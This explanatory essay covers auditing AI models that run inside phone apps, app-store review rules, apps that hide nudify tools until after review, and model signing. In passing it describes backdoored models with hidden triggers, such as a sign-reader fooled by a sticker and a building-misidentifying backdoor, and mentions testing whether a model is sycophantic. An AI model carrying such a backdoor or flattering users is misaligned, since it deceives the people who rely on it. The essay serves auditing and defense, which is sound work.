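# Auditing on-device AI models shipped inside consumer apps

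## What is an on-device model, and what could it hide?

An on-device model is a trained AI model that is stored and runs on the user's phone, tablet or computer instead of on a company's server. Such models suggest replies to messages, read barcodes, translate text and recognize what is in a photo. Some come inside a single app, while others are part of the operating system or browser and are shared by many apps.

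West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* that outside researchers could see little of this kind of analysis while it ran in the cloud. Its move onto phones gave researchers models they could examine, and the paper studies those inside TikTok and Instagram. Such a study is an audit, in which someone other than the model's maker investigates what a model is, what it computes or what happens to its output. App stores, security researchers, regulators and operating system makers can all do one.

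An auditor tries to find or rule out hidden behavior, which is anything a model does, or is used for, that the user, the app store or the developer hasn't been told about. Developers may not know because they often rely on models that someone else trained. For example, ML Kit, Google's library of ready-made AI features for developers, runs by default on models that Google trained.

### One photo, four layers

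Seek, an app from the nature network iNaturalist, identifies plants and animals without an internet connection (the magazine Bay Nature, 2019). *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), a survey of attacks on phone-based AI and defenses against them, divides systems of this kind into four layers: input, model file, runtime and hardware isolation.

The input layer turns the camera's picture into numbers. Code in the app shrinks the picture to the size the model expects and rescales the colors. If the model takes images 224 pixels square, a common choice, the result is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The list doesn't show whether the picture is a photo the user decided to post or a frame the camera happened to catch, and the model processes whatever the app passes to it.

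The model file contains the model's structure (which calculations to do, in what order), its weights (the numbers set during training), and often a list of labels such as species names. Developers commonly shrink the file by quantization, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits and runs on a small device. The phone's copy may therefore differ from a better-known version of the same model. iNaturalist (2026) noted in July that version 2.30 of the model in its newer app is "slightly simplified for mobile", so someone who tests version 2.30 on the website is testing a slightly different model.

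The runtime is the software that loads the file, sets aside memory and sends the calculations to the phone's chips. On an iPhone, this can be Apple's *Core ML* or, for newer kinds of neural network on iOS 27, *Core AI*. Both use the main processor, the graphics processor and a chip section for AI that Apple calls the Neural Engine. An inference is one run of the model on one input.

Hardware isolation means running some or all of the model in a separate part of the phone's hardware whose contents other software is not supposed to read. Without it, the model runs in the phone's normal environment.

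The model's output is also numbers. In *Impressively Scary* (2025), an interview study with 21 users of Instagram and TikTok, participants saw Instagram's model return more than 500 concepts for a picture, each with a decimal between 0 and 1, while TikTok's returned an age and a figure named "boy_prob". Ordinary app code then acts on the numbers. In Seek, a clear identification turns the camera button green. The same code could also save the scores or send them to a server, and the model's calculation would be identical.

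Newer models can return sentences instead of scores, but the four layers stay the same. For example, Google's *Gemini Nano*, a language model for Android phones, can give an app a short written description of an image.

### Why companies moved models onto phones

Meta (2025) says that running models locally in Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Facebook makes responses quicker, lets features work offline, and keeps data with the user. End-to-end encryption gives Messenger a more pressing reason to run models locally, because Meta's servers cannot read the messages a model would need to process. Meta therefore moved its language-identification model, which other features such as translation depend on, to the phone. This also freed server capacity. Google similarly says that running Gemini Nano locally lowers the cost of each request.

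Jack West, the lead researcher on the TikTok and Instagram study, gave another reason for local processing in an account from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He said it saves money, but "it also allows for more data to be used." This complicates the argument that local processing protects privacy. Uploading every camera frame would be slow and expensive, and anyone watching the phone's network traffic might notice. A local model can process every frame at almost no cost to the company, and its conclusions fit in a few bytes. A company can therefore truthfully say "Your photos never leave your phone" even if its app has drawn conclusions from all of them.

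### How a model reaches the device

A bundled model comes inside the app package that the store reviews, which is convenient for an auditor because the app and its model arrive together. For example, the vision model in iNaturalist's Seek app took up 30 to 40 megabytes in 2019, when the whole download was 150 megabytes on an iPhone and 70 on Android. The model has changed since, most recently with a switch from version 2.17 to 2.20 that iNaturalist announced in January 2026.

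An app can also use a downloaded model, which it fetches after installation. ML Kit does this for translation and handwriting recognition. Its handwriting recognition supports more than 300 languages, far more than any one user needs. Apple's Core ML also lets an app download a model and prepare it for use while the app is running.

Some models downloaded after installation still come through the app store. With Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)*, developers upload models in "AI packs" along with the app, and Google Play delivers them at installation, shortly afterwards or on demand. Google allows only models in these packs, not program code. Developers can assign different packs to different phones according to memory, chip or handset model, so an auditor with one phone may never receive the file that runs on another.

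The operating system or browser supplies platform models, which many apps or websites share. Gemini Nano runs in AICore, an Android system service that also handles the model's updates. Google's Chrome browser has a local model too. According to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, iPhone apps can directly access the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, and can now send it pictures as well as text.

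An app that relies on a platform model may have no model file of its own to inspect. Only the instructions it sends to the model are specific to the app, and iOS 27 lets developers swap models, tools and instructions while the app is in use. The platform's owner can also make changes. For example, Google automatically updates the ML Kit models that apps share through Google Play services, without a new version of the app. An app may therefore behave differently even if its code has stayed the same.

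### Why a model file is harder to read than program code

Engineers write ordinary software line by line, and a reader can step through those lines to find out why the program did something. The interpretability researcher Josh Batson contrasted this with a trained model, which he said is closer to something grown, in a conversation published by Lawfare. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the inside of a large model as "vast matrices of billions of numbers." No single number stands for "moth" or "estimate the user's age".

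In June 2026 Apple introduced two on-device models, one with 3 billion weights and one with 20 billion. The larger one uses only 1 to 4 billion of its weights at a time, depending on the request, so an auditor who tries only a few kinds of request may leave much of the model untested.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested whether another AI model could read a network's weights. The networks were image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, tiny compared with an on-device model. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received every weight as text, but had no tools and could not run the networks. Some of the networks had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photos in ten classes. Claude named the collection with 90% and 92% confidence, and it found a real pattern in the final layer that separates vehicles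 from animals.

Then Ahmed renumbered the outputs, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude found the two groups again, but it got every pair of classes it interpreted wrong because it had taken the names from the collection's usual order. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that sorted animal photos. When Ahmed scrambled the weights so thoroughly that the network no longer worked, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10. These were mostly single runs with one model, so they don't establish the limits of what AI readers can do, but they show that a fluent and partly correct reading can miss what a network is for.

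Ahmed was responding to a more hopeful report by Takehi and colleagues, who found that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could identify the game a small network had learned to play by examining the network's weights. It also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of that model's weights, which shows that a very small change to a file can greatly change a model's behavior. But GPT-6 Astra could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter). It succeeded only when it could also inspect their attention patterns, which record how a model relates the pieces of a text as it processes them. This strongly suggests that auditors should run a model as well as read its weights.

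Some networks are written to be readable. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) has AI agents set a network's weights directly in code. One agent then describes the result in at most 200 words, and a fresh session tries to rebuild the network from the description. This approach may in time narrow the gap between accurate networks and understandable ones, but it does little for an auditor examining the trained models already on people's phones.

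### Five kinds of hidden behavior

The examples below are invented, except where they name a study.

1. An undisclosed conclusion about the user: the model works out something about a person that the app has not mentioned, as when TikTok's estimated age and gender from camera frames in the study by West and colleagues.
2. Errors that fall unevenly on groups: a skin-photo checker misses melanoma more often on dark skin than on light skin.
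3. A planted backdoor, meaning behavior that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present: a road-sign reader works normally until a certain sticker appears on the sign.
4. A change made after review: the store approves an app whose model recognizes landmarks, and a month later the app downloads a model that also recognizes faces.
5. Replacement or tampering on the device: someone alters the model file on a user's phone, and the app runs the altered copy as if it were the original.

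Sometimes only users are unaware of what a model does, and sometimes the developer is unaware too. A company that estimates its users' ages presumably knows that it does so, but it may not know that its model fails more often for one group than another if it never tested for that. A backdoor may also have been hidden from the developer, who took the model from a supplier in good faith.

In the security literature, Huang and colleagues sort attackers by whether they control the input, the model file or the running process, and they treat the model's secrecy as something to defend. That is reasonable from a developer's point of view, since a trained model is valuable and copying it is theft. But an app can draw undisclosed conclusions about its user without any attacker. Model protection, which includes encryption, obfuscation (deliberately making code or files hard to follow) and hardware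 isolation, obstructs an honest auditor about as well as it obstructs a thief.

### What an audit can ask

An auditor can ask whether the model file is the one its maker released, what the model computes, and what the app does with the output. People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three.

The narrowest question is whether the model file on the phone is the one the maker vouches for, which an auditor checks by comparing the two. A mismatch may reveal tampering, but it may also be innocent, because Core ML allows an app to retrain a model on the device with the user's own data, so each phone can legitimately have a different file. A match doesn't show that the maker's file was any good. If the maker itself swapped in a face-recognition model after review, the new file is still genuine, and an auditor can detect the change only if somebody has kept the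 old one.

An auditor learns what the model computes by studying its file or by running the model on test inputs and recording the results. Tests show whether the model makes more errors for some groups only if the test pictures include enough people from each group. A backdoor may go undetected no matter how many tests the auditor runs if none of them includes the trigger.

How the output is used depends on the app and the company behind it. Google states that AICore has no direct internet access and keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing them. That promise is meaningful, but it doesn't cover what an app does with the text it receives after asking for a description of a photo.

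Security testers test apps in two ways. Static analysis means examining an app's files without running it, and dynamic analysis means running the app on a device set up to record what it does. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, makes the same distinction in its definitions for mobile apps. Static analysis suits large numbers of apps and can find a model file, its labels and the code that calls it, but it works less well on encrypted files and anything the app downloads later. Earlier tools missed TikTok's vision models because they searched the higher-level Java code for signs of a model, while TikTok's models used a private file format and ran entirely in native code, the low-level instructions that the processor runs directly.

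Dynamic analysis avoids some of these problems by observing the model as it runs, including its actual inputs and outputs. It is laborious because most apps execute tens of thousands of functions a second, too many to record, so West and colleagues first had to narrow down where the AI was running. It also shows only what happened during the test, on that phone, with those inputs. Once the app has sent a score to a company's server, neither method can show what happens to it there.

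## What does app-store review check, and what does it miss?

Apple and Google review an app before it reaches users. They can require a working login and an explanation of anything unclear, and they can refuse to publish the app. University researchers can't do any of this, so the stores are better placed than researchers to check on-device models.

According to the April 2026 edition of Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app, and Apple scans each one for malware and other software that may affect users' safety, security or privacy. The guidelines require developers to give reviewers full access to the app, keep their servers running during the review, and explain features that aren't obvious. Google also combines automated scans with human review on its Play store.

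Malware scanners look for code that steals passwords, for example, or that matches known malicious software. A model that estimates ages does neither. A human reviewer will notice what appears on the screen but can't see an age estimate that the app never displays. As Apple describes them, neither check includes examining a model's weights or testing the model on a set of inputs.

Apple comes closest to judging a model's quality in its rule on medical apps. Developers must disclose the data and methods behind accuracy claims about health measurements, and Apple rejects the app if it can't validate them. Apple may also review an app more closely if it could give inaccurate medical information or be used for diagnosis. An app that checks skin photos for melanoma would probably get more attention than one that estimates ages. But the rule doesn't mention accuracy for different groups, so a melanoma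 checker that did well on average but badly on dark skin could satisfy it unless a reviewer asked for results by skin tone.

### Four rules and a diary app

Suppose a diary app ships with a model that guesses the user's mood from selfies. The app uses the guess to choose writing prompts and advertisements, and the developer doesn't disclose this to anyone. Four of Apple's rules are relevant to this app.

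Rule 2.3.1(a) gives Apple the clearest ground for rejecting an app that secretly guesses users' moods to choose writing prompts. The rule forbids "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features" and requires developers to describe new functionality in specific terms in their notes to reviewers. It applies whether the computation happens on the phone or on a server. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a feature. The developer could argue that the writing prompts are the feature and the mood guess is just how the app chooses them. That would be a fair defense of a sorting method, but it seems weak for a guess about someone's emotional state.

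In practice, Apple also relies largely on the developer's notes to learn about features. If the notes describe "personalized writing prompts" and the reviewer sees those prompts in the app, the reviewer has little reason to suspect that a model is analyzing the user's face.

Rule 2.5.14 requires explicit consent, and a visible or audible signal, when an app is "recording, logging, or otherwise making a record of user activity". Apple includes any use of the camera or microphone. If the diary app deletes the selfie but keeps the mood score, the score is arguably a record of user activity. If the app uses the score immediately and discards it, there may be no record for the rule to cover. Someone who agrees to take a selfie has already consented to the camera, and the rule doesn't require the developer to tell them what a model will conclude from the picture.

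Apple's advertising rule, 2.5.18, gets less attention but could matter more. Apps must let users see, without leaving the app, all the information used to target an ad at them. Apple also bans behavioral advertising based on sensitive data, such as health data. If the diary app used the mood score to pick an ad, it would have to show users the score, and might have to stop using it for ads altogether. This rule would not require the app to disclose the score if it used it only to pick writing prompts.

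Apple also applies these three rules to apps distributed outside the App Store in the European Union and Japan, through a more limited review called notarization.

The fourth rule, 5.1.2(i), mentions AI by name. Apple revised it in November 2025, and 9to5Mac reported that developers must now clearly disclose when they share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. The diary app shares nothing, so it complies. If it sent the selfies to another company's chatbot to make the same guess about mood, it would need permission.

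A developer's complaint on Apple's forum, *iOS App Review*, gives a rare view of how reviewers apply this rule. The developer's app, Tenkobo, ran mostly on the device and synced data through the developer's servers, but a paid feature also sent data to Gemini, Google's AI service. Apple repeatedly rejected the app and told the developer to disclose what data it would send, name the recipient, get the user's permission first, and cover all of this in the privacy policy. The developer said the app already did so, and sent a video to prove it.

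One side's account isn't enough to tell who was right. But the rejection shows that Apple enforces the rule and that a reviewer tried the app on a real device, an iPad Air. Apple objected to the app sending data to Gemini, so a developer could remove the objection by replacing Gemini with a local model. This would improve privacy, since another company would no longer receive the data. It would also remove Apple's only reason for requiring the developer to explain the AI processing to the user.

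### Privacy labels stop at the edge of the phone

Both stores publish developers' own summaries of their apps' data practices next to the download button. Apple introduced its privacy labels in December 2020, and Google followed with its data safety section in 2022.

Apple's and Google's privacy labels both use a narrow definition of "collect". Apple tells developers that an app collects data when it sends the data off the device and someone can then access it for longer than it takes to answer the request. Neither company requires developers to declare data that the app processes only on the device. A diary app could therefore estimate its user's mood on the phone every day and still correctly carry the label "Data Not Collected".

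If the app uploads the mood score, however, Apple's guidance tells developers to treat the score as separate data, because it was derived from local data and then sent off the phone. The developer would have to declare it even though the selfie stayed on the phone, but might not do so.

Early checks of the labels found frequent problems. Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* examined about two dozen iPhone apps in January 2021 and found more than a dozen with misleading or inaccurate labels. In *See No Evil* (2023), Mozilla compared the data safety sections of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. These are small samples of well-known apps from several years ago, so they are weak evidence of the error rate in 2026, but they show that neither store was reliably catching false declarations at the time.

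Fowler caught a false label by watching data leave the phone, and Mozilla compared labels with privacy policies. Neither method would reliably detect a conclusion that stays on the phone. It produces no network traffic, and a company that left it off the label may also have left it out of the privacy policy.

The researchers who studied TikTok and Instagram have proposed that the labels should also cover local AI processing. This would close the gap in the definition, and a company that left such processing off its label would be making a false statement that the store could punish. A label reading "uses on-device AI" would soon appear on almost every app, because so many use a local model for something, such as reading a barcode or suggesting the next word, and users would learn almost nothing from it. A list of what the app concludes about its user ("estimated age", "estimated mood") would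 be far more useful.

Even a well-designed entry would rely on the developer's honesty and knowledge. Apple already holds developers responsible for third-party components in their apps and tells them to choose carefully, but developers can't declare what a supplier hasn't told them.

### Is a downloaded model code?

The discussion so far assumes that the reviewer receives the model, but an app may download its model weeks after Apple has finished its review.

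Under Apple's Rule 2.5.2, apps "should be self-contained in their bundles" and may not download, install or execute code that introduces or changes features. The rule protects the value of review, since approval would mean very little if developers could replace an app's code at will afterwards.

But the rule covers code, and most engineers would call a model data. A model file can't open a network connection or read the user's contacts by itself. Apple does say that an app "compiles" a downloaded model before using it, but here the word means converting the model into a form that Core ML can load, rather than its usual sense of turning program code into something a processor can run.

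In July 2025 a developer asked Apple whether an app could download compiled models from the developer's own server, with no scripts or other executable code. The developer wrote that Apple's technical support staff had said that, to their knowledge, this broke no rule and existing apps did the same. The developer still wanted official confirmation from App Review, whose staff decide whether an app gets published. The request was sensible, since a company could build a whole product that depends on the answer.

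If the technical support staff were right, Apple's distinction is a reasonable defense against malware. It works less well against hidden behavior, because a new model can change what an app does without any new code. The code in the earlier landmark app passes a picture to a model, takes the highest score, and displays the matching name from a list of labels. If the developer replaces the model and the list after review, the same approved code could identify makes of car, or people, and the reviewer would never have seen it do so.

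An app's code and permissions limit what a new model can change. Replacing the model won't let code written for images process speech, or give an app camera permission it didn't already have. A new model can change more when the app's code is more general.

If an app relies on a language model supplied by the platform, the developer can change what the app does by sending it new written instructions from a server, without the app downloading new code or a new model. For example, the developer of an assistant that summarizes the user's notes could instruct it the next day to look for signs of debt in them as well.

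Apple's April 2026 guidelines had a broader rule for the Mac. Rule 2.4.5(iv) barred apps in the Mac App Store from downloading "additional code, or resources to add functionality or significantly change the app" from what reviewers saw. A model is surely a resource, so this rule gave Apple a firmer basis for objecting to a downloaded model on a Mac than rule 2.5.2 gave it on an iPhone.

Rule 2.3.1(a) still required iPhone developers to describe new features to App Review and make them available for review, however those features arrived. A landmark-recognition app that began to recognize faces without telling Apple would have broken that rule even if the download itself was allowed. Apple would have had grounds to remove the app, but its main problem was detecting the violation, which an ordinary review of the original package would not have revealed.

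Smaller changes are harder to classify. Suppose a developer replaces its app's age estimator with one that is faster but misjudges the ages of Black teenagers more often. The app's features and screens stay the same, so the developer would probably not think there was anything to report.

### Google delivers some of the models itself

Google similarly bars Play store apps from downloading executable code from outside the store, except code that runs in an interpreter with limited access to the phone, such as JavaScript on a web page that the app displays. Google's examples of executable code are all formats for compiled Android programs and don't include model files, so the question the iPhone developer raised applies to Android too.

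The main difference is Play for On-device AI. When a developer ships a model through the service's AI packs, Google has the model file, knows which version went to which kind of device, and could compare a new version with the old one.

Google doesn't necessarily examine the models it hosts in AI packs, and developers can keep models on their own servers instead. A developer with something to hide would presumably do that, so Google is likely to have the best view of the developers it has least reason to worry about. Google could require all downloaded models to come through the store, but it would then have to decide how to treat apps that let users choose from thousands of freely available models, a legitimate and popular feature.

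Google also has a policy on AI-generated content, which requires developers of apps that generate text, images or other media to prevent prohibited output and let users report offensive output from within the app. Aquino (2026), writing for Google in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, says that AI features have brought new safety challenges, including fake intimate images of people who never consented.

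The content policy is useful because it applies to an app's output, so a developer can't escape it by moving the image generator from a server to the phone. But it only covers output that the app shows to people. A model that silently estimates the user's age produces two or three numbers that users never see, so they can't use the report button to flag them.

### Features that appear after approval

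On October 16, 2026, Apple added rule 2.5.19, aimed at "bait-and-switch" apps, which behave one way during review and another way after approval. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, points out that Apple described the change as strengthening existing protections and said it already banned such apps. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) support this, since the November 2025 edition contains the same ban on hidden and dormant features as the April 2026 edition.

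Apple had reasons to repeat itself. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in January the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified dozens of "nudify" apps in the App Store, which use AI to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. In April the group reported that the store's own search suggestions and ads were leading users to such apps. *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (すまほん!!, 2026), a Japanese article on the new rule, also describes apps that turned into gambling sites after Apple approved them, so the trick isn't confined to AI.

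A rule about changed behavior suits on-device models better than a rule about downloaded code. It should apply to the landmark app that starts recognizing faces, whether the change came from new code, a new model or new instructions. Apple's announcement focuses on harmful capabilities, with nudification as the example, so it is less certain that Apple would use the rule against an app that estimates age without disclosing it.

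Apple changed rule 1.2 on the same day. In April the rule covered social networks and apps with user-generated content. Rijo quotes a new version that also covers apps in which users "create" or "generate" content and specifically mentions AI content creation apps. Developers must filter objectionable material before users post it, respond to reports, and be able to block abusive users. Those who don't fix violations after a warning can be removed from the store.

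Apple evidently wrote these requirements with online services in mind. An online service can inspect each image on its server and close abusers' accounts. If the model runs on the phone, the user may make an image offline and never post it. The developer would have to put the filter on the phone too, and the filter would then be another on-device model that someone has to check.

### The apps that showed reviewers something else

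Two weeks later, a large case of bait-and-switch became public. AI Forensics, a nonprofit research group, had traced a network of apps that offered everyday services, such as trying out hairstyles, and concealed tools for making sexual deepfakes. According to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), the group identified 444 app records, though these were never all on sale at once. On September 11, 2026, it could still find 27 of the apps on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store.

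The researchers studied the code of one of the Android apps, which claimed to edit hair and clothes. It opened as an ordinary photo editor for people who installed it directly from the store, but those who came from certain advertisements on Meta's platforms could get a web page inside the app with the deepfake tools. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, explains that the apps contacted a server that controlled whether these tools were unlocked. The researchers could not work out all the conditions, but arriving through an explicit advertisement was one of them.

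Apple told *Wired* that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them". After the review, the developers replaced the contents of the website that each app loaded. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps, and 林 adds that it did so after journalists supplied the web domains involved. Google had already removed most of the related apps from its store before the journalists asked about them.

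The researchers' account suggests that reviewing apps again after approval would often fail, although Apple's explanation, which is about timing, points to that remedy. A reviewer who reinstalled the hairstyle app from the store would have seen the harmless photo editor again, whatever the date. To find the other interface, the reviewer would have had to come to the app through the right advertisement, as customers did.

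The case shows that developers can defeat store review with a remote switch, but it only makes it plausible that they could hide an on-device model the same way. A server controlled whether the tools were unlocked, and the tools themselves appeared on a web page. This suggests that servers also generated the images, although neither Gangwar nor 林 states where that happened. Nobody reported finding a deepfake model stored on users' phones.

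It is plausible because little would have to change. An app that can let a server choose which web page to show can also let it choose which model to download. Developers have an ordinary reason to do this because phones differ in memory and processing power, so a reviewer couldn't treat the request itself as suspicious.

A hidden model might be harder to catch than the deepfake network, which had to advertise to get customers. The researchers found more than 84,000 advertisements that matched the network's pattern from January 2026 onwards, and they linked many of the apps to one another through the configuration of their websites. An app that secretly estimates its users' moods wouldn't need to advertise that feature, so researchers would have no such advertisements to find. If the app kept its results on the phone, there would be no network traffic to reveal the model either.

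A more direct way to check apps that generate images is to give them a picture and see what they produce. Researchers did this with 155 face-swap apps in 2026. 林 reports that 109 of them, about 70%, produced a nude face-swap for all four sets of test images. None of the apps studied described itself as a nudification tool, so a reviewer who relied on descriptions would have had no warning. The test works as well for a model on the phone as for one on a server, and a store could run it before approving an app. It works because the result appears on the screen. To test the diary app in the same way, a reviewer would first have to know that there was a mood score, and then find it inside the running app.

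## What does a signature on a model prove?

Digital signatures make it easy to detect when an app later loads a different model from the one the store reviewed. Software companies have used them for decades, and AI developers have had a common way to sign models since 2025.

### Hashes and keys

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello", which differs by one bit, begins 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two people can check that they have the same model by comparing 64 characters.

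A hash doesn't show where a file came from. An attacker who can replace a model on a server can usually also replace the hash published next to it. A recorded hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, but not whether they were ever the right bytes (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*).

A digital signature links a file to a person or company. The signer has two mathematically related keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. A program uses the private key to calculate a signature from the file's hash. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file, but not to create a new signature. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file.

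### Signing a three-file model

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software, built with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the signature format.

Suppose a company releases a landmark-recognition model as three files: the weights, the list of landmark names, and the settings. The signing program hashes each file, puts the three hashes in a list, and signs the list. It saves the list and signature in a separate file, leaving the model files unchanged.

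To verify a copy, a recipient checks the signature on the list, hashes the three files again, and compares the results. In this invented example, someone has changed one byte of the weights:

| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash of the recipient's copy |
|---|---|---|
| weights.bin | 91c4… | 5e07… |
| labels.txt | d83a… | d83a… |
| settings.json | 40fb… | 40fb… |

The first row doesn't match, so verification fails. The recipient learns that the file has changed, but not whether the cause was an attack or a faulty download. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates such a failure with IBM's Granite 3.2 language model. Verification succeeded at first, but once the configuration file was missing, the program reported "Signature mismatch".

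Signing the whole list also prevents someone from mixing files from different versions. If the company signed each file separately, someone could combine the new weights with last year's list of names. Every signature would be valid, but the app could label the Eiffel Tower as Big Ben.

Now suppose an employee plants a backdoor during training, so that the model misidentifies any building with a certain sticker on it. The company doesn't notice and signs the model. All three hashes match on every user's phone, so verification succeeds. The result is correct, because this is the model the company released.

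Something similar happened with ordinary software in December 2024, when attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision project. According to Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026), the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release system and carried valid attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen password-like token, and those files had no attestations. Investigators could therefore tell the batches apart, but a user who checked the first batch's attestations would have found nothing wrong.

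Google (2025) acknowledges this limit by saying that signing works if "the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised", but its conclusion that each user "can trust the model" goes too far. Users can trust that nobody has altered the model since its maker signed it. A signed melanoma checker can still miss more cancers on dark skin, and a signed age estimator can still run without the user's knowledge.

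### A public record of signatures

A signature is only as reliable as the protection of the private key. Anyone who steals the key can sign anything in the company's name, and checking the signature won't reveal the forgery.

Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF's software uses by default, reduces this risk by making keys temporary. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft, and receives a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that links a new key to that account. The developer signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature in a transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but not removed. After that, the developer no longer needs the private key.

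The log doesn't stop an attacker who breaks into the developer's account from signing a bad model, but it makes the signature hard to hide. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model as if the company had approved it. The company can find the unexpected entry if someone there monitors the log.

A log like this could also help auditors of phone apps. If the maker of the landmark app had to log every model it shipped, an auditor with only one phone to test would still know when the model changed and how many versions were in use. The log contains hashes rather than models, so the auditor would still need the model files to find out that the new version recognizes faces.

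A signature also wouldn't show how the file reached the phone. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that, for software in general, a file keeps the same signature wherever its publisher uploads it. A model from Google Play would have the same signature as a copy from the developer's own server.

### What an app's signature covers

iPhones and Android phones already check a signature when they install an app. It covers the files in the app package, including any bundled model. If someone changes the model in a copy of the landmark app, the signature no longer fits. They could sign the altered package with their own key, but Android would refuse to install it as an update to the original app.

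A signature protects users from strangers more than from the developer or its suppliers. The app's publisher signs the app but may have got the model from another company. If the model was compromised when it arrived, the app's signature covers the compromised file.

A downloaded model arrives after the developer has signed the package, so the package signature can't cover it. An encrypted connection protects the file in transit, but doesn't help if an attacker has broken into the server. Developers can add their own check by putting either the model's hash or a public key in the app. The hash ties that version of the app to one exact file, while the key lets the app accept any model the developer signs later. An app store worried about changes after review should prefer the hash, but many developers will prefer the key because it lets them update the model without updating the app.

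Google Play delivers AI packs in two ways. It installs some along with the app as an Android package, and Android checks the package's signature. It puts packs that arrive later in the app's own storage. Google's instructions for using those later packs cover finding the folder and opening the files, but not checking a signature on the model.

Google's control of delivery still offers some protection. Developers update AI packs together with the app, so each version of the app has a known set of models. If Play doesn't recognize the app, for instance because the user installed it from somewhere else, Play may ask for confirmation and update the app before delivering the pack. These measures make it harder for an outsider to swap the model, but they don't prevent the developer from uploading a bad one.

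Apple and Google have even more control over platform models because they run both the operating system and its updates. They can protect a model as they protect other system files, which is probably better protection for users than most app developers could provide. An outside auditor also needs a published hash for each version to confirm that a phone has the standard model and to notice when it changes.

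In 2024 the Android Developers Blog called it crucial to ensure that models run as intended on devices, and pointed developers to tools for verifying a device's integrity. Such tools can help an app detect modified system software on a phone. But an unmodified phone will run whatever model an app gives it, so auditors can learn little about the model from a clean result.

### What signing can't fix

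The case for signing models rests mainly on what can go wrong before they reach an app. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues describe these risks in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a position paper at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Developers download models from hubs, websites where anyone can share them, and have to trust the descriptions. The paper cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular hub. Attackers could have used these tokens to upload models under other people's names. It also cites researchers who found more than a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face, and models that impersonated those of well-known organizations.

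Signing helps protect against stolen accounts and impersonation because a false model would have the wrong signature or leave a public trace. Meiklejohn and colleagues expect critics to object that it is too early to standardize and that signing adds too much overhead. Their measurements are good evidence against the second objection. On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing a 14-gigabyte model took 1.36 seconds. Verification took about 0.006 seconds more than hashing alone. Phones are slower, but the model in Seek was about 400 times smaller, so computing time hardly explains why an app would skip the check.

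The paper also says that signing alone tells users nothing about what a model does or how it was produced. To help show how a model was produced, the paper proposes that companies publish a cryptographic commitment to their training data, a short value that fixes the contents of a list without revealing them. A photographer could then ask whether her portraits helped to train a mood-guessing model, and the company could prove whether they were on the list while keeping the rest secret. In the paper's tests, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took a tiny fraction of a second.

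But a dishonest company could leave the portraits off the list, train on them anyway, and then truthfully prove that they weren't on it. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a regulator could see the data and check the training, or that the company could train the model on hardware that records what happened. They also discuss purely mathematical proofs of training, but none was yet practical for large models.

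### Signed claims and lists of ingredients

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, wants companies to sign a model's files and also statements about the model. Its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes claims about integrity ("this model has this hash"), provenance ("we made it from these inputs by this process") and properties ("it got this score on this test"). Every claim names the party that makes it.

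For the melanoma checker, a provenance claim could identify the photo collections used in training, and a property claim could give the error rate for each skin tone. Apple's reviewers could ask for both. The developer might lie, but it would have signed a specific false statement about a specific file, which is much easier to act on than vague marketing. The Coalition also allows other parties to add claims. A hospital could test the model and sign its own results, and anyone with the same file could rely on them.

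In the Coalition's view, companies should first sign their models, then link each signature to those of the models and data they built on, and finally add detailed records that software can check automatically. For example, a company could then block any model that lacks a signed test result. The paper says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. In June 2025, OpenSSF's format had a space for such records but didn't yet support them.

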